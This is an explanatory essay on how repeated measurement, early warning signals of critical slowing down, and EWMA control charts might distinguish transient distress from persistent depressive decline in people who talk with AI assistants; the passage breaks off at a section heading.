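# Telling passing distress from lasting decline across a user's conversations with an AI assistant

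## Passing distress, lasting decline and what an assistant can see

Moods rise and fall with events, and most low periods pass, but sometimes a person's usual state gets worse and stays worse. Psychologists and psychiatrists try to tell the two apart by measuring the same person repeatedly. The problem now also arises for AI assistants such as ChatGPT, because people return to them for months and write about how they feel.

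In the autumn of 2024 Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old policy analyst who had left her job in Washington and spent the summer travelling, told her parents that she was anxious and sleeping badly. They thought her job search was the cause. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts that by Thanksgiving she was worse, and for the first time she used the word "depression". She died by suicide in early February 2025. Her therapist had not known that she was suicidal. Months later her family learned that she had been confiding in ChatGPT, in a log of nearly 1,800 pages.

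Her parents' first interpretation was reasonable. Poor sleep and worry in someone between jobs fit a hard few weeks about as well as they fit the start of a depression, and only later events showed which it was. What would an observer have needed to know that autumn to tell passing distress from lasting decline?

### The two-week line

Transient distress is low mood or anxiety that follows an event and fades within hours or days, after which the person is back at their usual level. Persistent decline is a worsening in a person's usual level of mood or functioning that lasts at least two weeks. The two-week minimum comes from the diagnosis of depression. The World Health Organization's overview page *Depression* distinguishes depressive episodes from regular mood changes partly by their length, since the episodes last most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks.

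The two-week mark is a convention, and little evidence supports it. *Empirical evidence for definitions of episode, remission, recovery, relapse and recurrence*, a systematic review, found few studies that followed people from the start of an episode. In two of them, about half of episodes ended within three months, and the true share is probably higher because people forget short episodes. So a decline can last longer than two weeks and still end on its own.

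The standard measure of depressive symptoms over those two weeks is the PHQ-8, which asks how often people have been bothered by each of eight problems: low mood, loss of interest, poor sleep, tiredness, changed appetite, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, trouble concentrating, and restlessness or slowness. People rate each problem from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total between 0 and 24. A total of 10 or more indicates at least moderate symptoms. Walther, Junker and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in depressive symptoms in Germany's adult population 2008–2023*, used this cutoff in surveys of 74,096 people and found that 14.8% of German adults scored 10 or more in 2023, up from 7.5% in 2020.

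The PHQ-8 is the PHQ-9 without its ninth question, which asks about thoughts of death and self-harm. Leaving it out barely affects how well the questionnaire detects depression. *Equivalency of the diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-8 and PHQ-9* (Wu, Levis and colleagues, 2019) pooled data on 16,742 people from 54 studies and found a correlation of 0.996 between the two total scores. But a PHQ-8 score contains no direct information about suicidal thoughts.

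The second gap, which matters more for detecting decline, is that a single score describes a person's state but doesn't show whether it has changed. Someone who has scored 12 for ten years has not declined this month, while someone who went from 2 to 9 probably has, even without reaching the cutoff. Detecting a decline requires knowing the person's baseline, meaning the average and spread of their scores when they were well.

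### Four courses

Suppose a person rates how down they feel on a scale from 0 to 100 and usually scores around 20. In a spike, the score jumps to 70 after a quarrel, stays high for four days and is back at 20 within the week. In a long reaction to an event, it rises to 60 after a bereavement and takes six weeks to come down. In a sudden step, it climbs to 50 within a few days and stays there, with or without an obvious cause. In a slow drift, it gains a point every other day and reaches 50 after two months.

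On the third day, the spike, the long reaction and the step look much the same. The drift has moved by only a point and a half, too little to stand out. More data from those three days would not help much, because the courses differ mainly in what happens afterward.

The long reaction is also hard to fit into the definitions. It outlasts two weeks, so a rule based on duration alone counts it as persistent decline, though the person may be grieving normally and recovering. *Transitions in depression* (Smit, Snippe and colleagues, 2022) followed 56 Dutch patients who had recovered from depression and were coming off antidepressants, a group in which many could be expected to relapse. One participant had three weeks of raised scores directly after a friend's death and did not regard this as a return of depression.

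The study's rule for a lasting worsening had two numerical parts. Each week for six months the participants filled in a depression questionnaire. An increase counted as reliable if

(score this week − average of the first two weeks) / √(2 × SEM²) > 1.645,

where SEM is the questionnaire's standard error of measurement. The factor of 2 is there because a difference between two scores carries the error of both, and 1.645 is the value that chance alone would exceed 5% of the time. On this questionnaire the rule came to 8.5 points. The increase also had to persist for three weeks in a row, unless the patient started or stepped up treatment, or interrupted the tapering, before then. Separately, two psychologists and a psychiatrist read what the participants had written and said, and judged whether the change had affected their daily lives.

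Of the 56 patients, 33 got worse by both standards. For 10 of them, both the scores and the patient's account showed that symptoms had returned suddenly, which on a weekly questionnaire means within a week. For 14, both showed a gradual return. For the other 9, the scores had jumped but the patient's account did not support a sudden change. The two standards agreed much more closely on whether someone had relapsed (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on how the relapse had happened (0.49).

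These proportions can't be assumed to hold for chatbot users. The participants had a history of depression, were at a risky moment, and were willing to answer hundreds of questionnaires, which put off many of those first recruited. Among chatbot users too, though, steps and drifts both occur often enough that a method which catches only one of them will miss many people. Another sample leans further towards drift. In *Association between acute critical life events and the speed of onset*, 100 depressed patients estimated how long their current episode had taken to develop. It was a week or less for 22 of them, and the average was about 75 days. These estimates relied on the patients' memory for mood, which is not very good.

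### Asking in the moment

Psychologists use experience sampling (ESM), also called ecological momentary assessment (EMA), to avoid relying on people's poor memory. They ask a person the same short questions about the present moment several times a day. *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology* (Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues, 2024) gives "Right now, I feel happy" as a typical item, with answers on a scale from "Not at all" to "Very much". Early studies used paper forms and beeping wristwatches, which phones have since replaced.

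The usual schedule is about ten prompts a day at semi-random times for a week. This captures someone's ordinary ups and downs fairly well, but a week is too short to catch a decline, so studies of relapse run for months with fewer prompts at fixed times. Smit and colleagues sent participants five text messages a day, three hours apart, for four months. Each set of questions took about two minutes and had to be finished within half an hour. The typical participant answered 542 times, or 88% of the prompts.

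A questionnaire can cover two weeks in a few minutes, but it asks people to average a fluctuating mood from memory, and memory distorts it. *Tinnitus Measured in Everyday Life*, a review that also covers momentary studies of other conditions, describes a comparison by Ben-Zeev and Young in which depressed inpatients remembered 7 of 13 symptoms as worse than they had rated them at the time. In contrast, *Current State and Future Directions of Technology-Based Ecological Momentary Assessment and Intervention* reports that Torous and colleagues, who spread PHQ-9 items over the day in a phone app, got more severe answers from the app than from the paper form. Because the bias apparently varies in direction and size, it can't simply be subtracted. *Ecological Momentary Assessment as a Measure of Intervention Change* points out that interviews with a clinician also depend on what patients remember,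 though skilful questioning may help.

Momentary ratings can pick up worsening mood in people who do not relapse. When Smit and colleagues tested the single item "I feel down" for sudden and gradual increases, 23 participants had only sudden increases, 7 only gradual ones, 17 both and 9 neither. So 47 people had a statistically significant rise in daily low mood, but only 33 had a confirmed return of depression, which means at least 14 felt measurably more down for a while without relapsing. The two kinds of change also often happened at different times.

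### Whose change, and when

Much of the early evidence on warning signs in mood came from comparing people with one another. Helmich and colleagues describe studies that collected about a week of momentary ratings from people with and without mental health problems. Those with problems tended to have more variable moods and higher autocorrelation, which is how strongly one measurement resembles the one before it. This doesn't show that a given person's autocorrelation rises in the weeks before they fall ill, which can only be tested by measuring the same person through those weeks. The same limit applies to text. Even if depressed users wrote shorter messages than other users on average, a short message would not be a sign of decline in someone who has always written short messages.

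Forecasting a decline is also different from detecting one. Forecasting means warning of the decline while the person is still at their usual level, and detecting means noticing soon afterwards that the level has changed. Forecasting leaves more time to act but requires more informative data. The two overlap slightly. Raising an alarm on the fourth day of a sudden shift means detecting a change that has already happened, but it also means predicting that the change will last two weeks. It is also unclear how early a forecast can come and still count. Helmich and colleagues regard it as unsettled whether a warning one or two months before a relapse is a true or false alarm.

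### A model with four terms

A simple model helps to keep these things apart:

observed score = slow level + fast fluctuation + effect of context + measurement error

The slow level is the value that a person's scores move around, and it changes over weeks, if at all. The fast fluctuation is the mood's movement around that level, including the after-effects of events, and it fades. Context covers the circumstances at the time of measurement, such as a deadline, a holiday or the flu, which affect scores for as long as they last. Measurement error is anything that changes the answer but not the mood, such as a careless tap, a misread question or a gradual change in how someone uses the scale.

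Persistent decline is a change in the first term, the level, which transient distress leaves unchanged. A spike belongs to the second term. So does a long reaction, but it fades so slowly that for weeks it looks like a change in level. The level itself can shift in a step or drift gradually. Rottenberg's parents attributed to context, in this case the job search, what seems to have been at least partly a matter of level.

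The four terms can't be observed separately, but they can be estimated from many scores because they behave differently over time. If single scores scatter around the level with a standard deviation of 15 points, one score gives the level with a typical error of 15. Averaging 70 scores, five a day for two weeks, would reduce the error to 15/√70, or about 1.8 points, if the scores were independent. They are not, because a bad morning tends to continue into the afternoon. With an autocorrelation of 0.5, the variance of the average is roughly (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 3 times larger, and the error rises to about 3.1 points. That is still small enough to detect a move from 20 to 30. Two scores in the same fortnight, far enough apart to be independent, leave an error of more than 10 points, which is too large to detect that move.

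Averaging across conversations can't filter out circumstances that last as long as the averaging period. Two weeks of flu look like two weeks of decline, and a month of job hunting may look like a month of it. Telling them apart requires knowing about the flu or the job hunt.

The model simplifies by adding its terms together, while in real depression they interact. Helmich and colleagues describe someone who becomes more sensitive to small setbacks, so that sadness lingers and joy is brief. This affects both the level of the first term and how the second changes over time.

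### How often an alarm is right

Any rule for raising an alarm will miss some real declines and flag some people who are not declining. Sensitivity is the share of real declines that the rule flags, and specificity is the share of people without decline whom it does not flag. Someone who receives an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be right. This probability, called the positive predictive value, depends on sensitivity, specificity and how common decline is among the people monitored.

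Walther and colleagues cite a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.86 each for the PHQ-8 at its cutoff of 10, measured against diagnostic interviews for major depression. Suppose that a detector of decline did equally well, and that it watched 10,000 people:

| Share in decline | Declines flagged | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86 of 100 | 1,386 of 9,900 | 6% |
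| 5% | 430 of 500 | 1,330 of 9,500 | 24% |
| 15% | 1,290 of 1,500 | 1,190 of 8,500 | 52% |

The middle row matches WHO's figure for the share of adults who experienced depression in 2019. New declines in any one fortnight must be rarer than depression as a whole, so the top row is probably closer to what an assistant would face across all its users. In that row, about 16 of every 17 alarms would be false.

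A detector can also be worthless when its figures look only mediocre. Helmich and colleagues give the example of a detector with 40% sensitivity and 60% specificity. It flags 40% of the people who are about to get worse and 40% of those who are not, so an alarm carries no information. They add that live monitoring tests each person again with every new observation, which raises the overall chance of a false alarm. Correcting for this statistically lowers sensitivity.

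Accuracy also varies from one population to another. With a specificity of 0.86, the PHQ-8 would flag about 14% of a population in which nobody was depressed, yet only 7.5% of German adults reached the cutoff in 2020, so its specificity in that survey must have been considerably higher. In *PHQ-9 and PHQ-2 for Screening Depression in Chinese Rural Elderly*, the PHQ-9 had a specificity of 0.95 at the same cutoff, but even so only 53% of the people it flagged had depression. *Utility of PHQ-2, PHQ-8 and PHQ-9 for detecting major depression* found that a PHQ-8 cutoff of 7 worked best in Spanish primary care. A threshold tuned on clinic patients may therefore not suit people who use an assistant for everyday tasks.

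### With and without memory

An assistant without memory has only the current conversation. In the model's terms, it has one score, or a few from the same hour, and no baseline to compare them with. It cannot tell a person whose usual level is 50 from one who was at 20 a month ago. It can sensibly ask how long this has been going on, but the person will answer from memory, with the distortions that experience sampling was meant to avoid.

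An assistant that carries notes from one conversation to the next could in principle do better. OpenAI told NPR that it trains ChatGPT to recognise warning signs that emerge over time, and the company's safety summaries, short temporary notes about earlier high-risk conversations, are one example of such notes. How much notes help depends on what they include. A note that reads only "user was distressed" fits all four courses equally well. To show a change of level, notes need dates and some record of ordinary weeks, and to separate level from context, they also need to mention the flu and the job search.

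Researchers have proposed several ways to detect a lasting decline. Those who study critical slowing down hold that people recover more slowly from small upsets as they near a tipping point, so rising autocorrelation or variance in their scores could give warning before the average level changes. Control charts compare a running average of recent scores with limits set from the person's own baseline, which gives much less advance warning. Bayesian change-point models estimate a probability for each possible date of the change and update it with every new score, rather than just raising an alarm. Some researchers would drop ratings and have a language model detect the change from what people already write. Others think an assistant should ask people directly instead of guessing, repeating the same few questions over the weeks.

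## The view that mood slows down before it collapses

The most ambitious of these proposals is based on critical slowing down, an idea from the mathematics of dynamical systems. Ecologists and climate scientists were already using this mathematics to look for signs of approaching collapse in lakes and ocean currents. The proposal's advocates in psychology think the sudden onset of depression resembles such a collapse.

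### Two stable states

In this theory, health and depression are both stable states. A healthy person's mood drops after bad news and then recovers, because sleep, company and interest in things support one another. A depressed person's mood may lift after good news and then sink again, because the symptoms also reinforce one another. Poor sleep causes tiredness, tired people see fewer friends, and being alone gives them more time to worry, which disrupts the next night's sleep.

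An attractor is a state to which a system keeps returning. Theorists usually picture it as a basin in a landscape, with a ball in it. The ball's position represents the person's current mood, and the basin's depth represents how strongly it holds the ball. A slow change, such as mounting debts, can make the healthy basin shallower. The ball still rests in the same place, so average mood hardly changes, but each setback pushes the ball further and it takes longer to roll back. At the tipping point, the healthy basin disappears and the ball rolls into another basin, which represents depression. Paying off the debts may then not be enough to restore the person's earlier mood.

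This view fits some of what clinicians see. Depression is hard to shake off once it has set in, and symptoms often change suddenly. Cui, Olthof and colleagues (2025) say in *Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology* that about half of patients have at least one sudden change during treatment. The theory would also explain why a minor setback sometimes brings on a serious episode in someone who coped with worse a year earlier. It appeals in practice because slower recovery should be visible whatever the cause, so nobody would need to know why a person was becoming vulnerable.

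### The two signals

Suppose that a person's score is x points above its usual level, and that it recovers at a rate k, in proportion to the distance left. After a time t, what remains of the upset is

x · exp(−k t).

Everyday events keep adding new disturbances, which the simplest version of the theory assumes to be small, random and unrelated to one another. Two ratings taken a time d apart then share only what is left of the first, so

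autocorrelation = exp(−k d).

The variance follows from a balance. Recovery shrinks the variance V at a rate of 2kV, while new disturbances add to it at a constant rate s². The two cancel out when

V = s² / (2k).

As k falls towards zero, the autocorrelation rises towards 1 and the variance grows without limit. Researchers call these two rises early warning signals.

Suppose someone rates how down they feel five times a day, three hours apart, on a scale from 0 to 100. When they are well, their recovery rate k is 0.5 per hour, so half of any upset fades in about 1.4 hours. If a quarrel adds 30 points, fewer than 7 of them remain three hours later. The autocorrelation between consecutive ratings is exp(−1.5), or 0.22, and the standard deviation might be 5 points. If k falls to 0.1, 22 of the 30 points remain three hours after the same quarrel. The autocorrelation rises to exp(−0.3), or 0.74,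 and the variance becomes five times larger, which raises the standard deviation to about 11, though the average score may not change.

The rise in autocorrelation depends heavily on the gap between ratings. With one rating a day, d is 24 hours, and the same fall in k raises the autocorrelation from almost zero to 0.09. Conversations with an assistant may be days apart, so they would show an even smaller rise. The variance doesn't depend on d, but it also grows with s², which rises if someone's life becomes more eventful, even if they recover as quickly as ever. So a rise in both signals is better evidence of slowing down than a rise in one.

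To find the signals in real data, researchers first subtract slow trends in the average, because a drifting average would itself raise autocorrelation and variance. They then calculate both figures within a window of, say, two weeks, move the window forward one rating at a time, and test whether the figures rise.

### From groups to one man

Van De Leemput, Wichers and colleagues (2014), in *Critical slowing down as early warning for the onset and termination*, used momentary ratings of four emotions from 535 people in the general population and 93 with depression to compare people with one another. Those whose depression scores later changed had higher autocorrelation and variance at the outset, and their emotions were more strongly correlated with each other. This comparison between people fits the theory but doesn't test it. The researchers also had depression scores only from before and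 after, and as Cui and colleagues point out, two scores can't show whether the change between them was sudden, as the theory requires, or gradual.

The first evidence from within a single person came from a 57-year-old man who had had several episodes of depression and was coming off venlafaxine, an antidepressant. *Critical Slowing Down as a Personalized Early Warning Signal for Depression* (Wichers, 2016) describes how he rated his mood and thoughts up to ten times a day for 239 days, for a total of 1,474 ratings. His dose went from 150 mg to zero over eight weeks, and neither he nor the researchers knew when the reduction had started. Around day 127, about a month after he stopped taking the drug, his weekly depression score jumped. Autocorrelation and variance, calculated in 30-day windows, had both risen beforehand. He and his psychiatrist later decided he should resume the medication.

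The theory predicts this pattern, and the blinding makes it less likely that his own expectations produced it. But one case can't show how often the same rises occur in people who stay well. The rise also overlapped with his withdrawal from a drug that acts on mood, which might have changed how his ratings fluctuated whether or not a relapse was coming. *An investigation of the potential clinical utility* followed four people in remission with daily surveys and found a warning sign before the one relapse among them, which leaves the same questions open.

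### Trials that counted false alarms

Later studies included people whose symptoms did not change suddenly. *Detecting impending symptom transitions using early-warning signals in individuals receiving treatment* (2023) followed 41 people with depression who were starting therapy. It looked for signals of sudden improvement, which the theory treats the same way as sudden decline. Participants rated their emotions five times a day for four months, 522 times on average. Autocorrelation rose in at least one emotion measure in 89% of those who then had a sudden improvement, but also in 62.5% of those who did not.

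Only nine people had such an improvement, so the percentages stand for 8 of 9 people and 20 of 32. Of the 28 people with a signal, 8 (29%) went on to improve suddenly, compared with 22% of everyone in the study. False alarms were likely because a rise in any one of several measures counted as a signal. For a single measure, the shares with a signal were about 44% and 27%. Rising variance was about equally rare in both groups.

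Bos, Schreuder and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipating manic and depressive transitions in patients with bipolar disorder*, followed 20 patients for about four months and collected an average of 491 sets of ratings from each. Eleven patients had a total of 15 sudden transitions, 8 into depression and 7 into mania. Every transition came after a signal in at least one of 17 momentary states, such as feeling tired or having racing thoughts. But patients who stayed stable had nearly as many signals. Their autocorrelation rose in 4.3 states on average, compared with 4.5 before a depressive transition and 5.6 before a manic one.

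In that study, a rise in autocorrelation increased the probability of a depressive transition from 36% to 46%. The absence of a rise was not reassuring, and a rise in the standard deviation was associated with a lower probability, 27%. Rises in a few states, including worry and being full of ideas, never occurred in the stable patients. But only seven stable patients had usable data, and with 17 states and two signals to test, some were bound to look perfect by chance. "Down", the most obvious item for depression, did not help predict transitions. Four patients had two transitions, and the states that gave a signal before the first often gave none before the second.

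Movement sensors would spare people the questionnaires. *Risk Ahead* analysed four months of sensor data from 25 people who were stopping antidepressants. Early warning signals appeared in 8 of the 16 who had a transition in depression and in 2 of the 9 who did not. If the signals were unrelated to transitions, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 18% of the time in a group this small. Falling activity was slightly more common in the people without a transition, though a clinician might have expected it to be a better warning sign.

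The best evidence for the theory comes from Smit, Helmich and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Slowing Down in Momentary Affect as Early Warning Signal*. They studied 37 formerly depressed people who were stopping antidepressants and each completed an average of 524 sets of ratings. Those whose depression came back had more than three times as many significant warning signals as those who stayed well. This was the first systematic evidence that the signals are more common before a recurrence. Even so, across different ways of running the analysis, the signals preceded only 32.9% of recurrences.

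Helmich and colleagues list nine studies that looked for rising signals within people. Four of them support a direct comparison of how often the signals appeared with and without a transition. The ranges come from different ways of analysing the same data:

| Sample | Ratings | Rising autocorrelation: before a transition | Rising autocorrelation: no transition | Rising variance: before a transition | Rising variance: no transition |
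|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At-risk young adults | Daily for 183 days | 24–30% | 24–30% | 30–38% | 33–40% |
| Adults with bipolar disorder | 5 a day for 122 days | 25–36% | 16–25% | 15–38% | 28–33% |
| Adults in treatment for depression | 5 a day for 122 days | 44% | 27% | 11% | 12% |
| Adults in remission from depression | 5 a day for 122 days | 37–42% | 6–22% | 26–37% | 6–11% |

The first row comes from *Anticipating Transitions in Mental Health in At-Risk Youths*, which followed 122 people with an average age of 23.6. The signals were as common without a transition as before one. This may be partly because the ratings were daily, and autocorrelation between daily ratings can change only a little. Another study in the list used ten ratings a day, but only on three days a week, and detected no signals before any of 22 relapses.

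The signals in the last row are informative. At best, they flagged 42% of recurrences and raised false alarms for 6% of the people who did not relapse. About half of the people in that study relapsed, so nearly nine in ten alarms would have been right. If only 1% of 10,000 people were about to decline, the same rates would give 42 correct alarms and 594 false ones, so only about one alarm in fifteen would be right.

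The trials also gave conflicting results about which signal matters. If k falls and nothing else changes, autocorrelation and variance should rise together. In the treatment study, only autocorrelation rose more often before a transition. Smit and colleagues found that the average trend differed between their groups for variance but not for autocorrelation. In the bipolar study, the two signals overlapped in 7% of cases before depressive transitions. Variance may rise alone because more is happening in someone's life. It may also fail to rise because people use a narrower part of the rating scale over time, which Helmich and colleagues mention as a problem in long studies.

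### Noise, sampling and speed

Better data might improve these results, but simulations suggest that the signals themselves are unreliable. Dablander, Pichler and colleagues (2023), in *Anticipating Critical Transitions in Psychological Systems Using Early Warning Signals*, simulated live monitoring of a system with two stable states. They varied the sampling frequency, the strength of random disturbances and how fast the system approached its tipping point. Whether the signals appeared depended strongly on the details of the system, although they are reputed to work in any system. They were also very sensitive to noise.

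A calculation shows why speed matters. In the simplest model of a tipping point, known as a fold, k is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the tipping point. Halfway there, k is still at 71% of its original value, which raises the autocorrelation for the person in the example above from 0.22 to 0.35. Two weeks of five ratings a day contain 56 pairs of neighbouring ratings from the same day, so the estimate has a standard error of about 0.13, which is as large as the rise.

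By the time k falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the person has covered 96% of the distance to the tipping point. If the approach took eight weeks at a steady pace, the dramatic figures in the example would appear only in about the last two days. A strong disturbance can shorten the warning further, because it can push the ball over the rim while the basin is still fairly deep.

The method has better prospects where instruments can measure very frequently. *Falling asleep follows a predictable bifurcation dynamic* treats falling asleep as the crossing of a tipping point and calculates both signals in five-minute windows of 100 samples. At five ratings a day, 100 mood ratings take 20 days to collect, during which the person's circumstances may change several times.

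Frequent measurement doesn't help if researchers measure the wrong thing. Morr, Boers and Ashwin (2023) showed mathematically that in a system with several dimensions, noise in some dimensions can prevent both variance and autocorrelation from signalling an approaching tipping point in another. Mood has several dimensions, so someone might be losing stability mainly in their sleep or anxiety while a researcher tracks how cheerful they feel.

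### The critique and the reply

In 2021 Helmich, Smit and others wrote in *Early warning signals and critical transitions in psychopathology* that evidence for personalised predictions was "mounting". Three years later Helmich, Smit and four other researchers concluded in their critique that there was little support for using the signals in clinical psychology. Most of the six had worked on the trials. Schreuder and Snippe, for instance, co-wrote the bipolar study.

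Besides the low sensitivity in the trials, Helmich and colleagues criticized the theory behind the signals. Even in ecology, a meta-analysis of 126 ecosystems found the signals before only 13% of transitions, although psychologists had adopted them on the assumption that they precede transitions in all kinds of systems. They occur only before certain kinds of transition, and only in measurements that capture the right variable at the right timescale. Nobody knows whether depression meets these conditions, so the hypothesis is nearly impossible to refute. Researchers can explain a missing signal by saying that it was the wrong kind of transition, and a false alarm by saying that a real transition went unnoticed. Helmich and colleagues also see some irony in the need to know these conditions, because part of the method's appeal was that it would work without that knowledge.

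Cui and colleagues defend the theory by arguing that the trials have not tested it properly. They draw three conditions for a proper test from a mathematical derivation for systems with many variables. The system must start from a stable point. Researchers must look for the signals shortly before the transition, excluding the transition itself, and in the same variables that undergo it.

Most of the clinical studies fall short of these standards. Patients with rapidly alternating bipolar disorder may have no stable point to start from, because their mood keeps moving in a cycle. For them, higher variance means wider swings and isn't evidence of an approaching change. The bipolar study also included the week in which the weekly score jumped, and a jump alone inflates both signals. Cui and colleagues also found no clinical study that used the same variables to identify the transition and to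 look for signals. Studies usually identified transitions from a weekly symptom questionnaire and looked for signals in momentary emotions. In their examples from physics and other fields, researchers used the same measurements for both.

This reply is partly persuasive, since a theory shouldn't be rejected for failing tests that break its assumptions. But the favourable results are open to the same objection. When Cui and colleagues reanalysed the data from the man who stopped taking venlafaxine, his weekly symptom scores appeared to leave a stable point, but his momentary ratings did not. The well-known rise in autocorrelation was in the momentary ratings, so it may have had nothing to do with his relapse.

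Cui and colleagues agree with the critics that the signals need further validation before clinicians use them, and they concede that other methods might predict better. They value the theory partly for what it could reveal about why people get stuck in depression. Their conditions also partly answer the charge that the theory can't be refuted, at least if researchers commit to them in advance. A study that measured the same symptoms several times a day for months, and found no signals before clear jumps from a stable level, would be hard to reconcile with the theory.

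Helmich and colleagues suggest measuring recovery directly instead of inferring it from ordinary fluctuations. Researchers would provoke a small emotional response at intervals, for example once a week in a laboratory, and time how long it took to fade. This would give an estimate of k without hundreds of questionnaires, though nobody has yet shown that it predicts relapse.

### Declines without slowing down

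Even if the theory is right about some depressions, others can begin without any signal. Suppose the person in the example drifts from a usual score of 20 to one of 50 over two months, while k stays at 0.5, so they still get over a quarrel within hours. The autocorrelation stays at 0.22 and the standard deviation at 5, although the person is now much worse. In the landscape picture, the basin has moved without becoming shallower. Helmich and colleagues give the example of a patient whose symptoms rise step by step as their antidepressant dose is reduced. Researchers also subtract slow trends in the average before they calculate the signals, which removes the only change in a case like this.

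Slowing down precedes some gradual changes, so drift and early warning signals can occur together. But there is no general reason to expect those signals when decline is gradual. Gradual decline is also common, as Smit, Snippe and colleagues found in their 2022 study of patients coming off antidepressants.

Sudden declines can also come without warning. A bereavement may push someone out of a deep, stable basin and into depression. Stopping a treatment overnight may remove the basin so quickly that no slow recovery can be observed. In both cases the person was resilient until the event, so no analysis of earlier ratings could have detected a loss of resilience.

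For some people, the slowing may come too late to be useful. Helmich and colleagues collected daily ratings from 29 adults with bipolar disorder for a year. Autocorrelation rose shortly before manic episodes, but it rose during depressive episodes rather than before them.

### Neither when nor in which direction

A low k means that someone is recovering slowly now, but it doesn't show when or whether they will reach a tipping point. Someone whose k has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3 might reach one next week, in three months, or never, depending on how fast k is still falling and what happens to them in the meantime. Bos and colleagues suggest that some of their false alarms came from patients who became unstable and then settled down again.

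The researchers in these trials avoided the question of timing by first finding the transitions in the completed data and then examining the period before each one. Bos and her colleagues, for example, tested for a rise in the two weeks before a known transition. Someone monitoring a person live doesn't know when a transition will come, and as of the 2024 critique nobody had tested the signals in live monitoring.

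The formulas also apply equally to improvement and decline. A disturbance that fades slowly may be a disappointment or a pleasant evening, and a shallow basin may be the healthy one or the depressed one. That is why the treatment study could look for the same signals before recovery. Hayes and Andrews (2020), in *A complex systems approach to the study of change in psychotherapy*, report that periods of increased fluctuation have preceded both sudden gains and sudden losses in the treatment of depression. A person's current state helps somewhat in judging the direction, since someone who is well has more room to get worse, but for someone with moderate symptoms a signal could mean improvement or decline.

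In *Anticipating the direction of symptom progression using critical slowing down*, Schreuder, Wigman and colleagues (2022) tried to predict whether symptoms would improve or worsen from the pattern of mood fluctuations. If the largest swings in recent ratings were mostly towards negative moods, their method predicted a worsening. For the man who stopped taking venlafaxine, it correctly predicted worse moods before his relapse. They then applied it to 122 young adults with a history of mental health problems, counting a prediction as correct only if a trend appeared and matched the later change in symptoms. The method was correct for 34 of them (27.9%), against 20.6% expected by chance, but the difference was not statistically significant. An alternative analysis gave 22.9% against 11.8%, which was significant, and the method did better for people with larger changes. These results justify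 another study, but they are far too weak to use for telling a person whether their symptoms will improve or worsen.

Research on the signals continues. *Building an Early Warning System for Depression* describes plans for the WARN-D project to test critical slowing down alongside predictors that machine-learning models find in the same data. *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (2026) still calls for more research before clinicians use the signals. Some of the critics have moved on to the simpler idea of watching the average and variability of a person's ratings. Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans (2026) develop control charts to do this in *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context*. Helmich and colleagues report that when researchers applied such charts to ratings first collected to study early warning signals, the charts flagged 45–82% of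 transitions towards depression, but also 11–42% of people who stayed well.

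## The view that a lasting shift can be caught as it happens

Researchers who use control charts try to detect a shift in a person's usual level soon after it happens, whatever the cause. This is a more modest aim than looking for early warning signals, and it doesn't require a theory of tipping points.

The charts were first developed for factories. In a tutorial for psychologists, *The Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Procedure for Detecting Changes*, Smit, Schat and Ceulemans (2022) explain them using a machine that fills water bottles. Even when the machine works properly, the amount of water varies slightly from bottle to bottle. An engineer measures this normal variation, sets limits around it, and inspects the machine if later bottles fall outside them. In mood monitoring, the chart tracks a person's mood ratings, and a rating outside the limits might lead to a call from a therapist.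 The limits are based on the person's own good weeks, so the chart doesn't flag someone just for being gloomier than other people.

### The running average

Psychologists mostly use a version called EWMA, short for exponentially weighted moving average. They first collect ratings during a baseline period when the person is well, average them by day, and calculate the mean and standard deviation (SD) of those daily scores. Each new daily score then becomes a standardised score:

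z = (score − baseline mean) / baseline SD.

The running average starts at zero and changes a little each day:

average today = 0.90 × average yesterday + 0.10 × z today.

The chart raises an alarm when this average exceeds

L × √(0.10 / (2 − 0.10)) = 2.40 × 0.23 ≈ 0.55.

The 0.23 is the standard deviation of the running average when nothing has changed. It is well below 1 because averaging smooths out most of the daily scatter. L is the number of these standard deviations the average may rise before the alarm goes off.

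With L at 2.40, someone who stays well goes an average of about 370 observations before the first false alarm, or roughly a year of daily scores. If false alarms come at a steady rate, a person who stays well all year has about a 63% chance of at least one. A higher L makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. The delay was small in a simulated example from the tutorial by Smit and colleagues, where a chart set for one false alarm in 1,000 observations detected a shift of 1 SD only three observations later than a chart set for one in 100.

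The formula for the limit assumes that each score is independent of the one before, which isn't true of moods. Averaging by day reduces the problem. Schat, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2023) compared six kinds of chart on simulated mood data and found that daily averages worked better than single ratings. EWMA and a related method based on cumulative sums clearly outperformed the older Shewhart charts, which don't accumulate small deviations.

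### Spikes, steps and drifts on the chart

It helps to work through a few cases without noise. One day at 3 SD above baseline lifts the running average to 0.30, and the chart raises no alarm. Two such days in a row lift it to 0.57, and it does. A steady rise of 1 SD passes the limit on day 8. A steady rise of 0.5 SD brings the average ever closer to 0.50 and never reaches the limit. (With real, noisy scores the average would wander around 0.50 and exceed the limit on about four days in ten, so an alarm would come eventually, and then come and go.)

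Either a large, brief rise or a smaller, longer one can therefore set off the chart. A single bad day has to be more than 5.5 SD above baseline to do so, but two very bad days set it off sooner than a week of moderately bad ones, so an alarm alone can't distinguish passing distress from lasting decline.

The four courses described at the start show the difficulty. Suppose the person's daily scores average 20 when they are well, with an SD of 10, and that every change except the drift begins at full size:

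| Course | First alarm | Time above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Spike to 70 for four days | Day 2 | 13 days |
| Rise to 60 after a bereavement, easing over six weeks | Day 2 | About six and a half weeks |
| Step to 50 that lasts | Day 2 | As long as the step lasts |
| Drift of a point every other day, up to 50 | Day 19 | As long as the higher level lasts |

Three of the four courses set off the alarm on the same day. They differ in how long the average stays above the limit, but even this is an imperfect guide, because the average falls by only 10% a day once scores return to normal. So a four-day spike keeps the chart in alarm for almost two weeks. Some researchers cap extreme scores at 3 SD, which shortens the alarm to eight days.

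The drift is the more encouraging case. The chart catches it on day 19, when the person's score has risen by 9.5 of an eventual 30 points, about a third of the full decline. Early warning signals might miss it altogether.

### Forty-one people coming off antidepressants

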